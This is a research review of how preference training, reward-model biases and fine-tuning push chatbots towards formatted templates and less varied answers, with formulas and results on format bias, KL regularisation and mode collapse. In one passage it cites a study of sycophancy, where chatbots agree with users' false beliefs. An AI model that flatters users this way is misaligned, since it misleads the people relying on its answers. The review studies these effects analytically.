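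*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found that people preferred Markdown much less strongly than most AI judges did. Two people compared 30 pairs of texts with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose, and chose Markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of five AI judges chose Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time. On a larger set of pairs, the share of choices for Markdown minus the share for plain prose was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o.

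Thirty pairs and two annotators are too few to establish how much people like formatting. We need that baseline to tell whether an AI judge exaggerates the human preference, and the two studies report very different baselines. The difference between GPT-4o and Gemini is more reliable because both judged the same pairs. It shows that AI judges don't necessarily have a strong format bias.

### When the plainer answer is better

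Researchers also test reward models on pairs where the plainer answer should win. The benchmark RM-Bench has three versions of each correct and incorrect answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one in Markdown. RM-Bench's hard setting, as *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, always pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one that is longer, more formatted or both. A reward model that relies on length or layout will do badly in this setting, even if it can usually recognise the right answer.

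In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models on this setting. The models chose the correct answer 52.5% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Because the setting combines length with Markdown, the result doesn't show how much formatting alone contributes.

The same five models did worse on real Arena votes where people preferred the shorter answer and it had no more formatting than the longer one. On average, they agreed with the voters on 32.8% of these pairs, with individual models ranging from 20.3% to 50.7%. The test deliberately excludes votes for the longer answer. If 60% of voters favour the longer answer, a model that correctly learns the average preference will still be wrong about the other 40%, and those are the only votes tested. The low score therefore shows that the models rely on length and style, but not that they rely on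 them more than the average voter does.

### Choosing among several drafts

Developers can use a reward model without any further training by having the chatbot write several drafts and keeping the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n selection, can turn a minority habit into the normal one. If 30% of drafts are structured and the judge always prefers those, the final answer will be plain only when every draft is plain. With eight drafts:

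$$P(\text{structured}) = 1 - 0.7^8 \approx 0.94$$

The share of winning drafts that are structured is 51% with two drafts and 76% with four. The drafts themselves have not changed, but a user who sees only the winners would think the chatbot usually writes structured answers.

Real judges also respond to content, which weakens the effect. Suppose that content scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and that structure adds half a point. A structured draft would then beat a plain one 64% of the time, and the best of eight would be structured about 46% of the time. Selection can change the share of structured answers only if drafts for the same request differ in format. If a chatbot always uses a list for 30% of requests and never for the rest, choosing among its drafts leaves the share at 30%.

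Zhang and colleagues found that bold text and lists became moderately more common in the chosen answers when a reward model had more drafts to choose from. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote the drafts, and the reward model had been deliberately biased towards both kinds of formatting. The share of chosen answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. The same reward model had favoured the formatted version in at least 80% of pairs with identical words. A strong preference for formatting in such pairs can thus have a fairly small effect on which drafts are chosen when the drafts also differ in content.

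### From reward model to chatbot

Training can go further than selection because it changes the drafts themselves. Zhang and colleagues began with a version of Llama 3 8B that was trained only with supervised fine-tuning and almost never used bold text. They then tuned it in three ways with the same deliberately biased reward model. In offline DPO, all the training answers came from the starting model. In iterative DPO, the model wrote new answers after each of three rounds. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also learns from new answers during training.

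| Version | Answers with bold text | Answers with a list | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Offline DPO had little bold text to reinforce because the starting model produced so little. In iterative DPO, bold text increased slightly in the first round, which gave the reward model more answers containing it to score highly in the next. The KL penalty also affects how far a chatbot shifts towards the formatting that a reward model scores highly.

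The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 tripled under iterative DPO. The tuned model may well have become more useful, but some of the improvement could come from the bias the experiment was studying, because AlpacaEval 2 uses a GPT-4 judge and corrects for length but not for bold text. Scores on mathematics and code changed much less, though those tests are a poor measure of the quality of everyday answers.

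The researchers had planted the biases in this experiment, but two other teams got similar results when they tuned the same starting model with reward models that had no planted bias. One team's model used bold text in 41.5% of answers and lists in 48.7%, and the other's used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%.

Bold text and lists still became more common when Zhang and colleagues removed formatted answers from the preference data, trained a reward model on the rest, and used it to tune Llama 3 8B Instruct. The reward model was built from the same model, which often uses both, so it may have inherited some of the preference. It may also have scored fuller answers higher, and these tend to contain more lists.

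### Correcting the reward model

Filtering also discards much of the data, because so many answers contain lists. In a later experiment, removing every pair with bold text or a list eliminated 57% of the data. The reward model trained on the rest had almost no format bias, but its accuracy on difficult chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%.

Zhang and colleagues did better with a reward model that gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for format. The model is trained so that the sum of the two predicts people's choices. Training also reduces the correlation between the quality score and the number of bold phrases or list items, and shifts it to the format score, which developers can then discard. This cut the win rate of bold versions from 89% to 50.5% and that of lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on difficult chat questions rose slightly to 72.8%. *Eliminating Inductive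 Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) brought both win rates close to 50% with a different method.

A target of 50% is appropriate only if formatting should never matter when the words are the same. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead tried to make the reward model agree with people. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as a list, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. Training on the new pairs taught the reward model to prefer a good answer without the feature to a worse one with it.

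This corrective training reduced average miscalibration from 39.4% to 32.5% with almost no change in overall accuracy. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. Miscalibration on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The reward models had already chosen structured answers about as often as people did, so training them to avoid lists moved them away from human judgment. Developers have to decide whether a reward model should ignore formatting or reward it as much as readers do, because a correction can achieve one of these aims without the other.

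Liu and colleagues' method changes an existing reward model without retraining it. The last step in a reward model multiplies its internal representation of an answer by a set of weights, *w*. The method finds a direction in that representation, *C*, that varies with a feature such as length or formatting, and removes some of it from the weights:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

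A λ of 0 changes nothing, and a λ of 1 makes the score independent of that direction. The researchers picked a separate λ for each feature and limited how much accuracy the reward model could lose on ordinary preference pairs.

Combining several of these edits raised average accuracy on RM-Bench's hard setting from 52.5% to 60.8%. Agreement with voters who had preferred the shorter, plainer answer rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The method corrects the features that most affect the scores on a new set of answers, so it doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

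### Length bias, then and now

Length was the first of these biases that researchers studied closely. By 2023 they had found that reward models often gave longer answers higher scores even when the answers were no more helpful, and that chatbots tuned on those scores became wordier. AlpacaEval's correction for length works much like Arena's style control.

The bias persists in some open reward models. When Liu and colleagues used one to tune a small Qwen model, its average answer grew from 274 words to 331. When they used an edited version of that reward model, the average was 285 words. Claude Sonnet 5, an independent judge, rated the shorter answers slightly higher for quality (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10). The edit also shortened a small Llama model's answers, but their quality was about the same.

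It has become harder to generalize about whether AI judges prefer longer answers. Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini 2.5 models favoured expanded answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version. When Soumik cut the shorter answer off, leaving it incomplete, all five models usually chose the complete one.

The old bias has partly reversed in newer judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) added padding to one of two answers and checked whether the judge changed its verdict. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the padded answer. Five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized padding, sometimes enough to reject the better answer, even though the prompt told them to ignore length. Padding can make an answer less clear, so some of these changed verdicts may be reasonable.

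Lukassen and colleagues did not test Markdown, and a judge that marks down padding may still be swayed by layout. Their results do show that a judge can be biased even when its verdicts don't change. They also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing text. For several irrelevant cues, such as a claim that most people preferred one answer, the typical model's probability moved by more than 10 percentage points without changing its verdict in about a fifth of cases. A developer who used those probabilities as rewards would pass the bias on to the chatbot, even where the judge still picked the right answer.

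## Why optimising for preferences narrows the range of answers

Training on preferences can make a chatbot's answers less varied even if the reward model scores every answer exactly as raters would. When raters slightly prefer one answer, an accurate reward model gives it a slightly higher score, and training can then make the chatbot give that answer almost every time. The size of this effect depends largely on β, the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the model close to the reference policy.

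### From scores to probabilities

For each request, reinforcement learning looks for the probabilities π that maximise the average reward minus the KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, and π_ref(*y*) is its probability under the reference policy. Suppose the model moves a little probability from one answer to another. At the best trade-off no such move can help, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every answer. Its worth is the answer's score minus a charge that grows as the answer becomes more probable than it was under the reference policy. For some constant *c*, every answer must therefore satisfy:

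$$r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = c$$

Solving for π(*y*) gives the optimum, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives more formally:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

*Z* only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so it cancels when we compare two answers:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

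A lead of β points multiplies an answer's odds by *e*, or about 2.7, and a lead of 10β points multiplies them by about 22,000. DPO has the same optimum.

Take the bulleted answer about freezing rice that 65% of people choose over a plain one, which gives it a lead of 0.62 points. If the reference policy writes the bulleted version 30% of the time, the optimum is:

| β | Odds of bullets multiplied by | Share of answers with bullets |
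|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 3.4 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 490 | 99.5% |

These figures describe where training would end if it ran to completion and the model could represent any set of probabilities. Real training often stops well before that point. Even with Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' deliberately biased reward model, only 27% of answers contained bold text. The formula therefore predicts the direction of training better than it predicts the final habits of a particular chatbot. A value of β can also only be interpreted alongside the scale of the scores, since multiplying both by ten leaves the optimum unchanged.

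Lowering β has a side effect that is easy to miss. As *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) points out, the KL penalty combines two separate terms:

$$-\text{KL} = \underbrace{-\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi(y)}_{\text{variety}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}_{\text{closeness to the reference}}$$

The first is the Shannon index, applied to whole answers. Lowering β lets the model learn more from raters, but it also weakens the only part of the objective that rewards variety. The paper uses the same formula to argue that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because any answer that starts with a nonzero probability keeps one. That is strictly true, but users will almost never see an answer with a one-in-a-million chance.

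### Typicality bias

People may reward an answer partly because it sounds familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and connect it to research in psychology, which has found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge easily processed text as more truthful. They represent familiarity by the probability that a base model gives to the text, and add it to the reward with a weight α:

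$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here *r*_true is the answer's actual quality. Putting this reward into the optimum turns the extra term into another power of π_ref:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When several answers are equally good, the quality term cancels and only the power γ remains. Suppose a model can produce four equally good metaphors for time, with the starting probabilities in the first row. The last column gives the effective number of answers, calculated from the Shannon index as in the Vendi score.

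| γ | River | Thief | Weaver | Sculptor | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 2 (α = β) | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 2.9 |
| 5 (α = 4β) | 79% | 19% | 2% | 0.1% | 1.8 |

The river wins although no rater thinks it a better metaphor. Familiarity acts as a tiebreaker, and training applies it to every answer.

The same process could make different companies' models more alike. If two models both start from the first row, they produce the same metaphor 30% of the time, and at γ = 5 this rises to 66%. The increase depends on both models starting with the same most common metaphor. If the river and the thief swap places in the second model, the two models' metaphors still match only about 30% of the time at γ = 5, because each model has concentrated on a different one.

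### What the HelpSteer test measures

To test for the bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same request and the same correctness rating. They measured how probable each answer was under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, and estimated how well the difference in probability predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

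The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one was rated higher about 59% of the time. The association also held across the full set of 28,283 pairs after an adjustment for correctness, with α between 0.46 and 0.49.

These values can't be put straight into the formula for γ, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the test used the average per token. The difference is very large for long answers. If we ignored it, an α of 0.57 at β = 0.1 would give a γ of 6.7 and raise the river to 87%.

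Suppose two answers are each 200 tokens long and differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token. According to the fit, the more typical one leads by 0.057 points and gets the higher rating 51% of the time. Summed over all 200 tokens, the difference in log-probability is 20, so the formula with the same α would give a lead of 11.4 points. That implies raters would choose the more typical answer more than 99.99% of the time. To match the fit, α must be 200 times smaller, or about 0.003. At β = 0.1, γ is then only 1.03, and the river stays at about 40%.

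The bias can still be harmful. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical per token scores about 0.35 points higher, which would multiply its odds by 33 at β = 0.1. But the size of the effect depends on the answers' lengths and how much they differ in typicality, so the published α can't be converted into a single γ that holds for every request.

The use of ratings adds more uncertainty. Raters scored the helpfulness of each answer separately, and the analysis then turned each pair into a winner and a loser, which leaves no place for ties. If the researchers dropped the ties, the estimate describes only pairs where raters saw a difference, and probably overstates the effect of typicality across all pairs.

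The direction of the association is much more certain, but familiarity may not be its only cause. Of two equally correct answers, the clearer one can be both more helpful and more predictable. Length is another possible cause. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that later tokens in an answer are easier to predict, which gives longer answers a higher average probability. The HelpSteer fit did not adjust for length, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be the well-known preference for longer answers.

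Zhang, Yu and colleagues also used five base models to compare the probabilities of chosen and rejected answers in four other preference datasets. The chosen answer was more probable in about 52% to 62% of pairs. This test is weaker because it did not control for correctness and because GPT-4 supplied the judgments in one dataset.

*Verbalized Sampling* says in its ICML 2026 abstract that typicality bias "plays a central role in mode collapse". The preference data support the more limited claim that people tend to choose text to which base models assign high probability. To measure how much the bias contributes to the loss of variety, researchers could tune the same model with and without the typicality component in the reward, then compare how varied the answers are.

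### Majority amplification

Training can also narrow the range of answers when raters have no special liking for familiar text and simply disagree. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers, one of which a share *p* of raters prefers. A reward model that fits the votes exactly gives that answer a lead of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so the optimum becomes:

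$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The next table shows how often the tuned model gives the majority's answer if the reference policy gave both answers equally often.

| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 60/40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
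| 80/20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically choose values between 0.01 and 0.1, where the model almost never gives the less popular answer, even if only a modest majority of raters prefers the other one.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the match at β = 1 also requires a reference policy that gives both answers equally often. If the reference policy gives the majority's answer 10% of the time and raters split 60/40, the tuned model gives that answer 14% of the time at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.1, rather than 60%. An even start is also unrealistic. When Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from two small language models, the reference model often put nearly all of the pair's probability on one answer.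 They suggest that length may be the reason, because a text's probability shrinks with every token.

The result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters' choices exactly, that the reward model learns them exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. With more than two answers, a similar model called Plackett-Luce must describe how people choose among all of them, and *p* becomes the share of people who like an answer best. The favourite can then dominate without majority support. If 30% of people liked the river best and seven other metaphors had 10% each, a model that used all eight equally often before training would use the river more than 99.9% of the time after training at β = 0.1.

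Slocum and colleagues overstate the result when they apply it to synonyms. They argue that even if a person has no strong preference between two words, the optimal model will use one of them nearly all the time. But under their formula, an exact tie leaves the words in the same proportions as before training. If raters lean 52/48, the model uses the favoured word 69% of the time at β = 0.1. That share approaches 100% only with a smaller β or a clearer preference.

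Amplifying the majority's preference can also be useful. If 80% of raters recognise the safe way to cool rice and the rest are careless, users are better off with a chatbot that gives the safe advice every time. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about the dataset they used, where raters disagreed 37% of the time. Much of that disagreement may be random error, which following the majority filters out. But the same calculation also removes differences in taste, because it doesn't distinguish them from careless mistakes.

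Their experiments at least partly fit the theory. After they tuned a version of the open model Mistral 7B with DPO, it was too confident, so the probabilities it gave to the options in multiple-choice tests matched its accuracy less well. When they increased the weight on variety separately, the model became better calibrated and its chat answers more varied. This is good evidence that the KL penalty's double role matters, but it doesn't show how much of the original loss came from disagreement among raters.

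### Is the objective built to collapse?

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make a more general argument that doesn't depend on where the scores come from. They say that under common settings, the best solution to the training problem is concentrated on a few answers, so better algorithms or more computing power would only bring the model closer to that solution.

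A popular response to lost variety is to reverse the KL penalty. The usual version, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's answers and charges for those that the reference policy rarely gave. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's answers and charges for dropping them, which sounds as though it should preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum for this version too:

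$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

The constant Λ is larger than the highest score and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For two answers that start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 points, the formulas give the better-scoring answer these shares:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 71% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95% |
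| 0.001 | practically 100% | 99.5% |

Forward KL narrows the range of answers less than reverse KL does, but it still narrows it when the penalty's weight, β, is small. Xiao and colleagues found that replacing reverse KL with other penalties from the same broad family did not make the model match its raters' preferences.

The optimal policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers only if scores differ and β is small. Two answers with the same score keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of β. Equal scores are common in training with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer typically scores 1. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too.

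GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-scoring answer to have a high probability. Compared with the model before training, however, all the variety among correct answers remains, so whether this is "collapse" depends on the baseline. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* is more careful than the title and says that common settings "tend to" produce concentrated targets.

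A small β can even help an unusual answer. Suppose a familiar answer is nine times as likely as a new one before optimisation, but the new one scores 0.2 points higher. The new answer becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below 0.2/ln 9, or about 0.09. A weak penalty favours whichever answer scores best, so it reduces variety but does not necessarily reduce originality.

GX-Chen and colleagues found more narrowing in one experiment than the formula predicts. They asked a small Qwen model to choose randomly between 1 and 2 and rewarded both answers equally. The optimum keeps the starting ratio between the two answers. In all but one of the ordinary training runs, however, the model ended up giving only one number, usually the 1 it had favoured at the start, so something in training must have widened the gap.

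Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) propose an explanation in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. In their simplified model of training, the push an answer receives is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, or how far its score exceeds the average. For example, a model might answer "1" 50% of the time, "2" 30% of the time and something invalid 20% of the time. If valid answers score 1 and invalid ones score 0, the average score is 0.8, so both valid answers have an advantage of 0.2. But "1" receives a push of 0.10 and "2" only 0.06, so the gap between their probabilities widens.

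Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong for ordinary chatbots. Their theorem leaves out the KL penalty, which would pull the ratio back towards its starting value. In the example, the push also weakens as invalid answers disappear, so the gap grows more and more slowly. The mechanism could still matter when the penalty is very weak, as in the experiment with 1 and 2.

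*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) suggests another possible cause: a model may be unable to represent the optimum it is trained towards. With right-or-wrong rewards and a very small β, that optimum is the reference policy with its wrong answers removed, which can still be varied. Dymetman built a tiny model that writes three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and counted a sequence as valid if its first and last digits matched. The model chose each digit based only on the previous one, so its choice of the third could not depend directly on the first. At β = 0.2, 97% of its outputs were 000, 111 or 222. At β = 0.1, 97% were 000, although nine sequences were valid.

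A chatbot can look back at its whole answer, so it doesn't have this limitation. But when Dymetman gave the tiny model enough memory to represent the ideal target, training still collapsed at small values of β. So even when the optimum is varied, the usual training methods may not find it.

Collapse does not always happen in practice either. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen chatbot on everyday requests with a reward model. Standard reinforcement learning reduced the variety of its answers, as measured by embeddings, from 0.220 to 0.193, but barely changed the number of distinct kinds of answer, from 4.0 to 3.9. Its vocabulary became more varied. The starting model had probably gone through post-training, so it may have had less variety left to lose. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models give answers more varied than the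 human answers they are supposed to match.

### What unbiased raters would change

All three accounts start from the same optimum and differ in where the reward comes from, though researchers sometimes present them as rivals. Typicality bias adds a bonus for familiar text, majority amplification derives the reward from divided votes, and GX-Chen and colleagues allow any reward.

The accounts lead to different predictions about better raters. If raters judged only quality and did not favour familiar text, α would be 0 and typicality bias would cause no narrowing. Equally good metaphors would keep their original proportions.

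Majority amplification would continue even with unbiased raters, because they could still disagree. If 60% sincerely preferred the river and 40% the thief, the river would still reach 98% at β = 0.1. Hiring more careful raters would help only if their preferences were more evenly split. If they agreed more, the model's answers would become less varied, though perhaps for a good reason.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that even perfect scores would concentrate the answers if β were small compared with the differences in quality. An answer that was only trivially better could then displace all the others. If answers were exactly equal in quality, the original imbalance between them would remain, and training dynamics might increase it.

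Preference data therefore can't be the whole explanation, contrary to the strongest claims about typicality bias. The objective can't be either, because it only magnifies differences already in the scores or the reference policy. Its formula doesn't favour headings over paragraphs, for example.

### Why layout can become a template

Majority amplification offers the most direct explanation of templated layout, because people and reward models tend to favour formatting. Zilinskas and colleagues estimated that the odds of winning were 11% higher with one standard deviation more bold text. If that difference were entirely due to a preference for bold text, the optimum at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the bolder version by 1.11¹⁰, or 2.8. Two versions that started out equally common would end up at 74% and 26%.

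Differences in content dilute this effect when a developer picks the best of several drafts, but they don't necessarily do so here. In the earlier best-of-eight example, where 30% of drafts were structured and structure added half a point, about 46% of the winners were structured. With the same scores, the optimum at β = 0.1 would make 98.5% of answers structured, as long as structured and plain drafts had equally good content on the whole. This is because structure gives every draft that has it the same multiplier, whether the content is good or bad.

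Preferences about layout also apply more widely than preferences about content, such as a liking for river metaphors in answers about time. A preference for lists can affect answers about rice, passports and back pain. The model gets a similar signal from thousands of requests, so it could easily learn a general habit of using lists.

However, each request has its own optimum. If raters like bold text in advice but not in translations, an ideal model would almost always use it in advice and almost never in translations. Its formatting would be predictable but still suit the request. One layout can spread to every kind of request only if the reward model fails to capture some of these distinctions, or if the chatbot carries the layout over to requests where it earns no reward.

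Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, provide a formula for how a trait spreads. They were studying chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs, but it works equally well for lists:

$$\text{change in share} = \frac{q(1-q)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

Here *q* is the share of the reference policy's answers that have the trait, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of *e*^(*r*/β) for answers with and without it. These averages give extra weight to the highest scores. Suppose plain answers always score 0, half of the lists score 1, and the other half score −1.2. Lists are slightly worse on average, but at β = 1 their share would rise from 30% to 39%, because the good ones gain more weight than the bad ones lose.

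Shapira and colleagues tested whether differences in reward predict if optimisation will make answers more or less likely to agree with a user's mistake. For each question, they scored 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. As predicted, choosing the highest-scoring of several drafts made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest. The same design would work for headings or bullets, by comparing formatted answers with plain ones.

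Typicality bias explains repeated ideas better than it explains formatting such as bold labels. A familiar metaphor is likely under almost any base model, but there is no general reason why a bulleted answer about rice would be more likely than a short paragraph. The bias could also explain recurring sentence patterns better than formatting, since most of the syntactic templates that Shaib and colleagues traced were already common in the original training text.

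The derivation of γ also treats the base model and the reference policy as the same model. In practice, the reference policy has usually been through supervised fine-tuning. If raters favour text that the base model finds typical, the optimum for equally good answers is:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\alpha/\beta}$$

Typicality bias would then pull answers back towards ordinary text, possibly away from a layout the model had learned from its examples. Those examples still affect the answers because they set the first factor. If fine-tuning has made a template common and raters neither favour nor dislike it, the reward does not make it less common.

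## Habits learned from example answers before preference tuning

A chatbot can learn a template before preference tuning, because supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate example answers. If 70% of the example answers to requests for advice open with a heading, a model that fits them perfectly will open 70% of its answers to such requests with a heading, even if nobody prefers headings.

A model that copies example answers should reproduce a habit at the rate it appears in them, whereas preference tuning with a small β can turn a slight preference for the habit into near-certain use. Sampling settings can still exaggerate a copied habit. A temperature of 0.6, which favours likely words, raises a 70% chance of a heading to about 80%.

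### Where OLMo 3 loses variety

The most detailed evidence comes from *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026). The Allen Institute for AI released a copy of OLMo 3 after each stage of training, so the researchers could compare 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. They collected 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions.

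The versions belong to three lines built on the same base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT examples were about 2.3 million answers from two teacher models, whose output they learned to imitate. Instruct models answer directly and learned from about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO.

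The table shows how much each stage changed the average embedding distance between answers, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Variety of wording, however, stayed level or rose on most tasks, as measured by EAD, a length-corrected count of different words and phrases. For stories in the Think line, embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 while EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80. The final model told more similar stories in more varied language, though EAD could have risen partly because the base model sometimes repeated itself within a story.

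The Think line therefore lost most of its variety before any preference training. The Instruct line is harder to interpret because its SFT started from the Think line's SFT model, which had only 38% of the original variety left. Training on the new examples raised this to 62%, and DPO then cut it to 39%. SFT thus sharply reduced variety with one set of examples and partly restored it with another. DPO removed more than a third of the remaining variety in the Instruct line but only about a tenth in the Think line, where it might have removed more if SFT had left more to remove.

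Karouzos and colleagues think the narrow range of teachers caused the large drop in the Think line. That is plausible, but the Instruct examples also differ from the Think examples by leaving out the reasoning and including requests to use other software. The researchers sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model, so the percentages might be different at ordinary settings. Because RL-Zero skipped both SFT and DPO, we can't tell from its 93% which of them does more damage. RL-Zero was also a much weaker assistant. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for the final Think and Instruct models.

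To test whether written reasoning itself steers the model towards a standard answer, the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning. Accuracy fell on the harder tasks, but answers became only slightly more varied on stories and a test of following instructions, and no more varied on the other tasks. The models had therefore learned to give less varied answers, and a user can't undo this by switching the reasoning off.

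### What a model inherits from its teachers

SFT does not always make a model less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* compares the chance *C* that two answers to the same prompt match in the model, *q*, and in the population it is supposed to imitate, *p*:

$$R = \frac{C(q)}{C(p)}$$

Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a survey question and 40% answer no. Two people picked at random agree 52% of the time. A model that says yes 90% of the time agrees with itself 82% of the time, so *R* is 1.58 and the model is too repetitive. A model that says yes half the time has an *R* of 0.96, so it is slightly too varied. The paper proves that the gap has a limit:

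$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The KL term measures how much worse the model predicts people's answers than a perfect model would. For the model that answers yes 90% of the time, the limit is 0.56 and the actual gap is 0.30. As training brings the KL term towards zero, the model's variety has to approach the population's.

With too little data, the error can be in either direction. Differences between training runs tend to make each model repetitive. For example, if half the runs produce a model that always says yes and half produce one that always says no, the answers are balanced across runs, but each model gives only one answer.

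The researchers fine-tuned four small Gemma and Qwen models on people's answers to three large surveys. Three of the four started with a median *R* between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On human solutions to programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64 and moved towards 1.

These results are compatible with the large loss in OLMo 3, because fine-tuning moves a model towards the level of variety in its examples, whether that is high or low. A survey supplies many people's answers to the same question, but chatbot training usually pairs each request with one good answer, so the model has to infer from other requests how much answers can differ. If two similar teachers wrote all the examples, a student model that imitated them perfectly would produce answers with as little variety as theirs.

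Developers still have a good reason to train models on a larger model's answers. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras found that a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on human-written news summaries beat the reference summaries 55% of the time, compared with 83% when it was trained on a larger model's summaries. However, training on the larger model's summaries also caused mode collapse. The judge was also an AI model and may favor summaries like the larger model's, so the improvement for human readers could be smaller.

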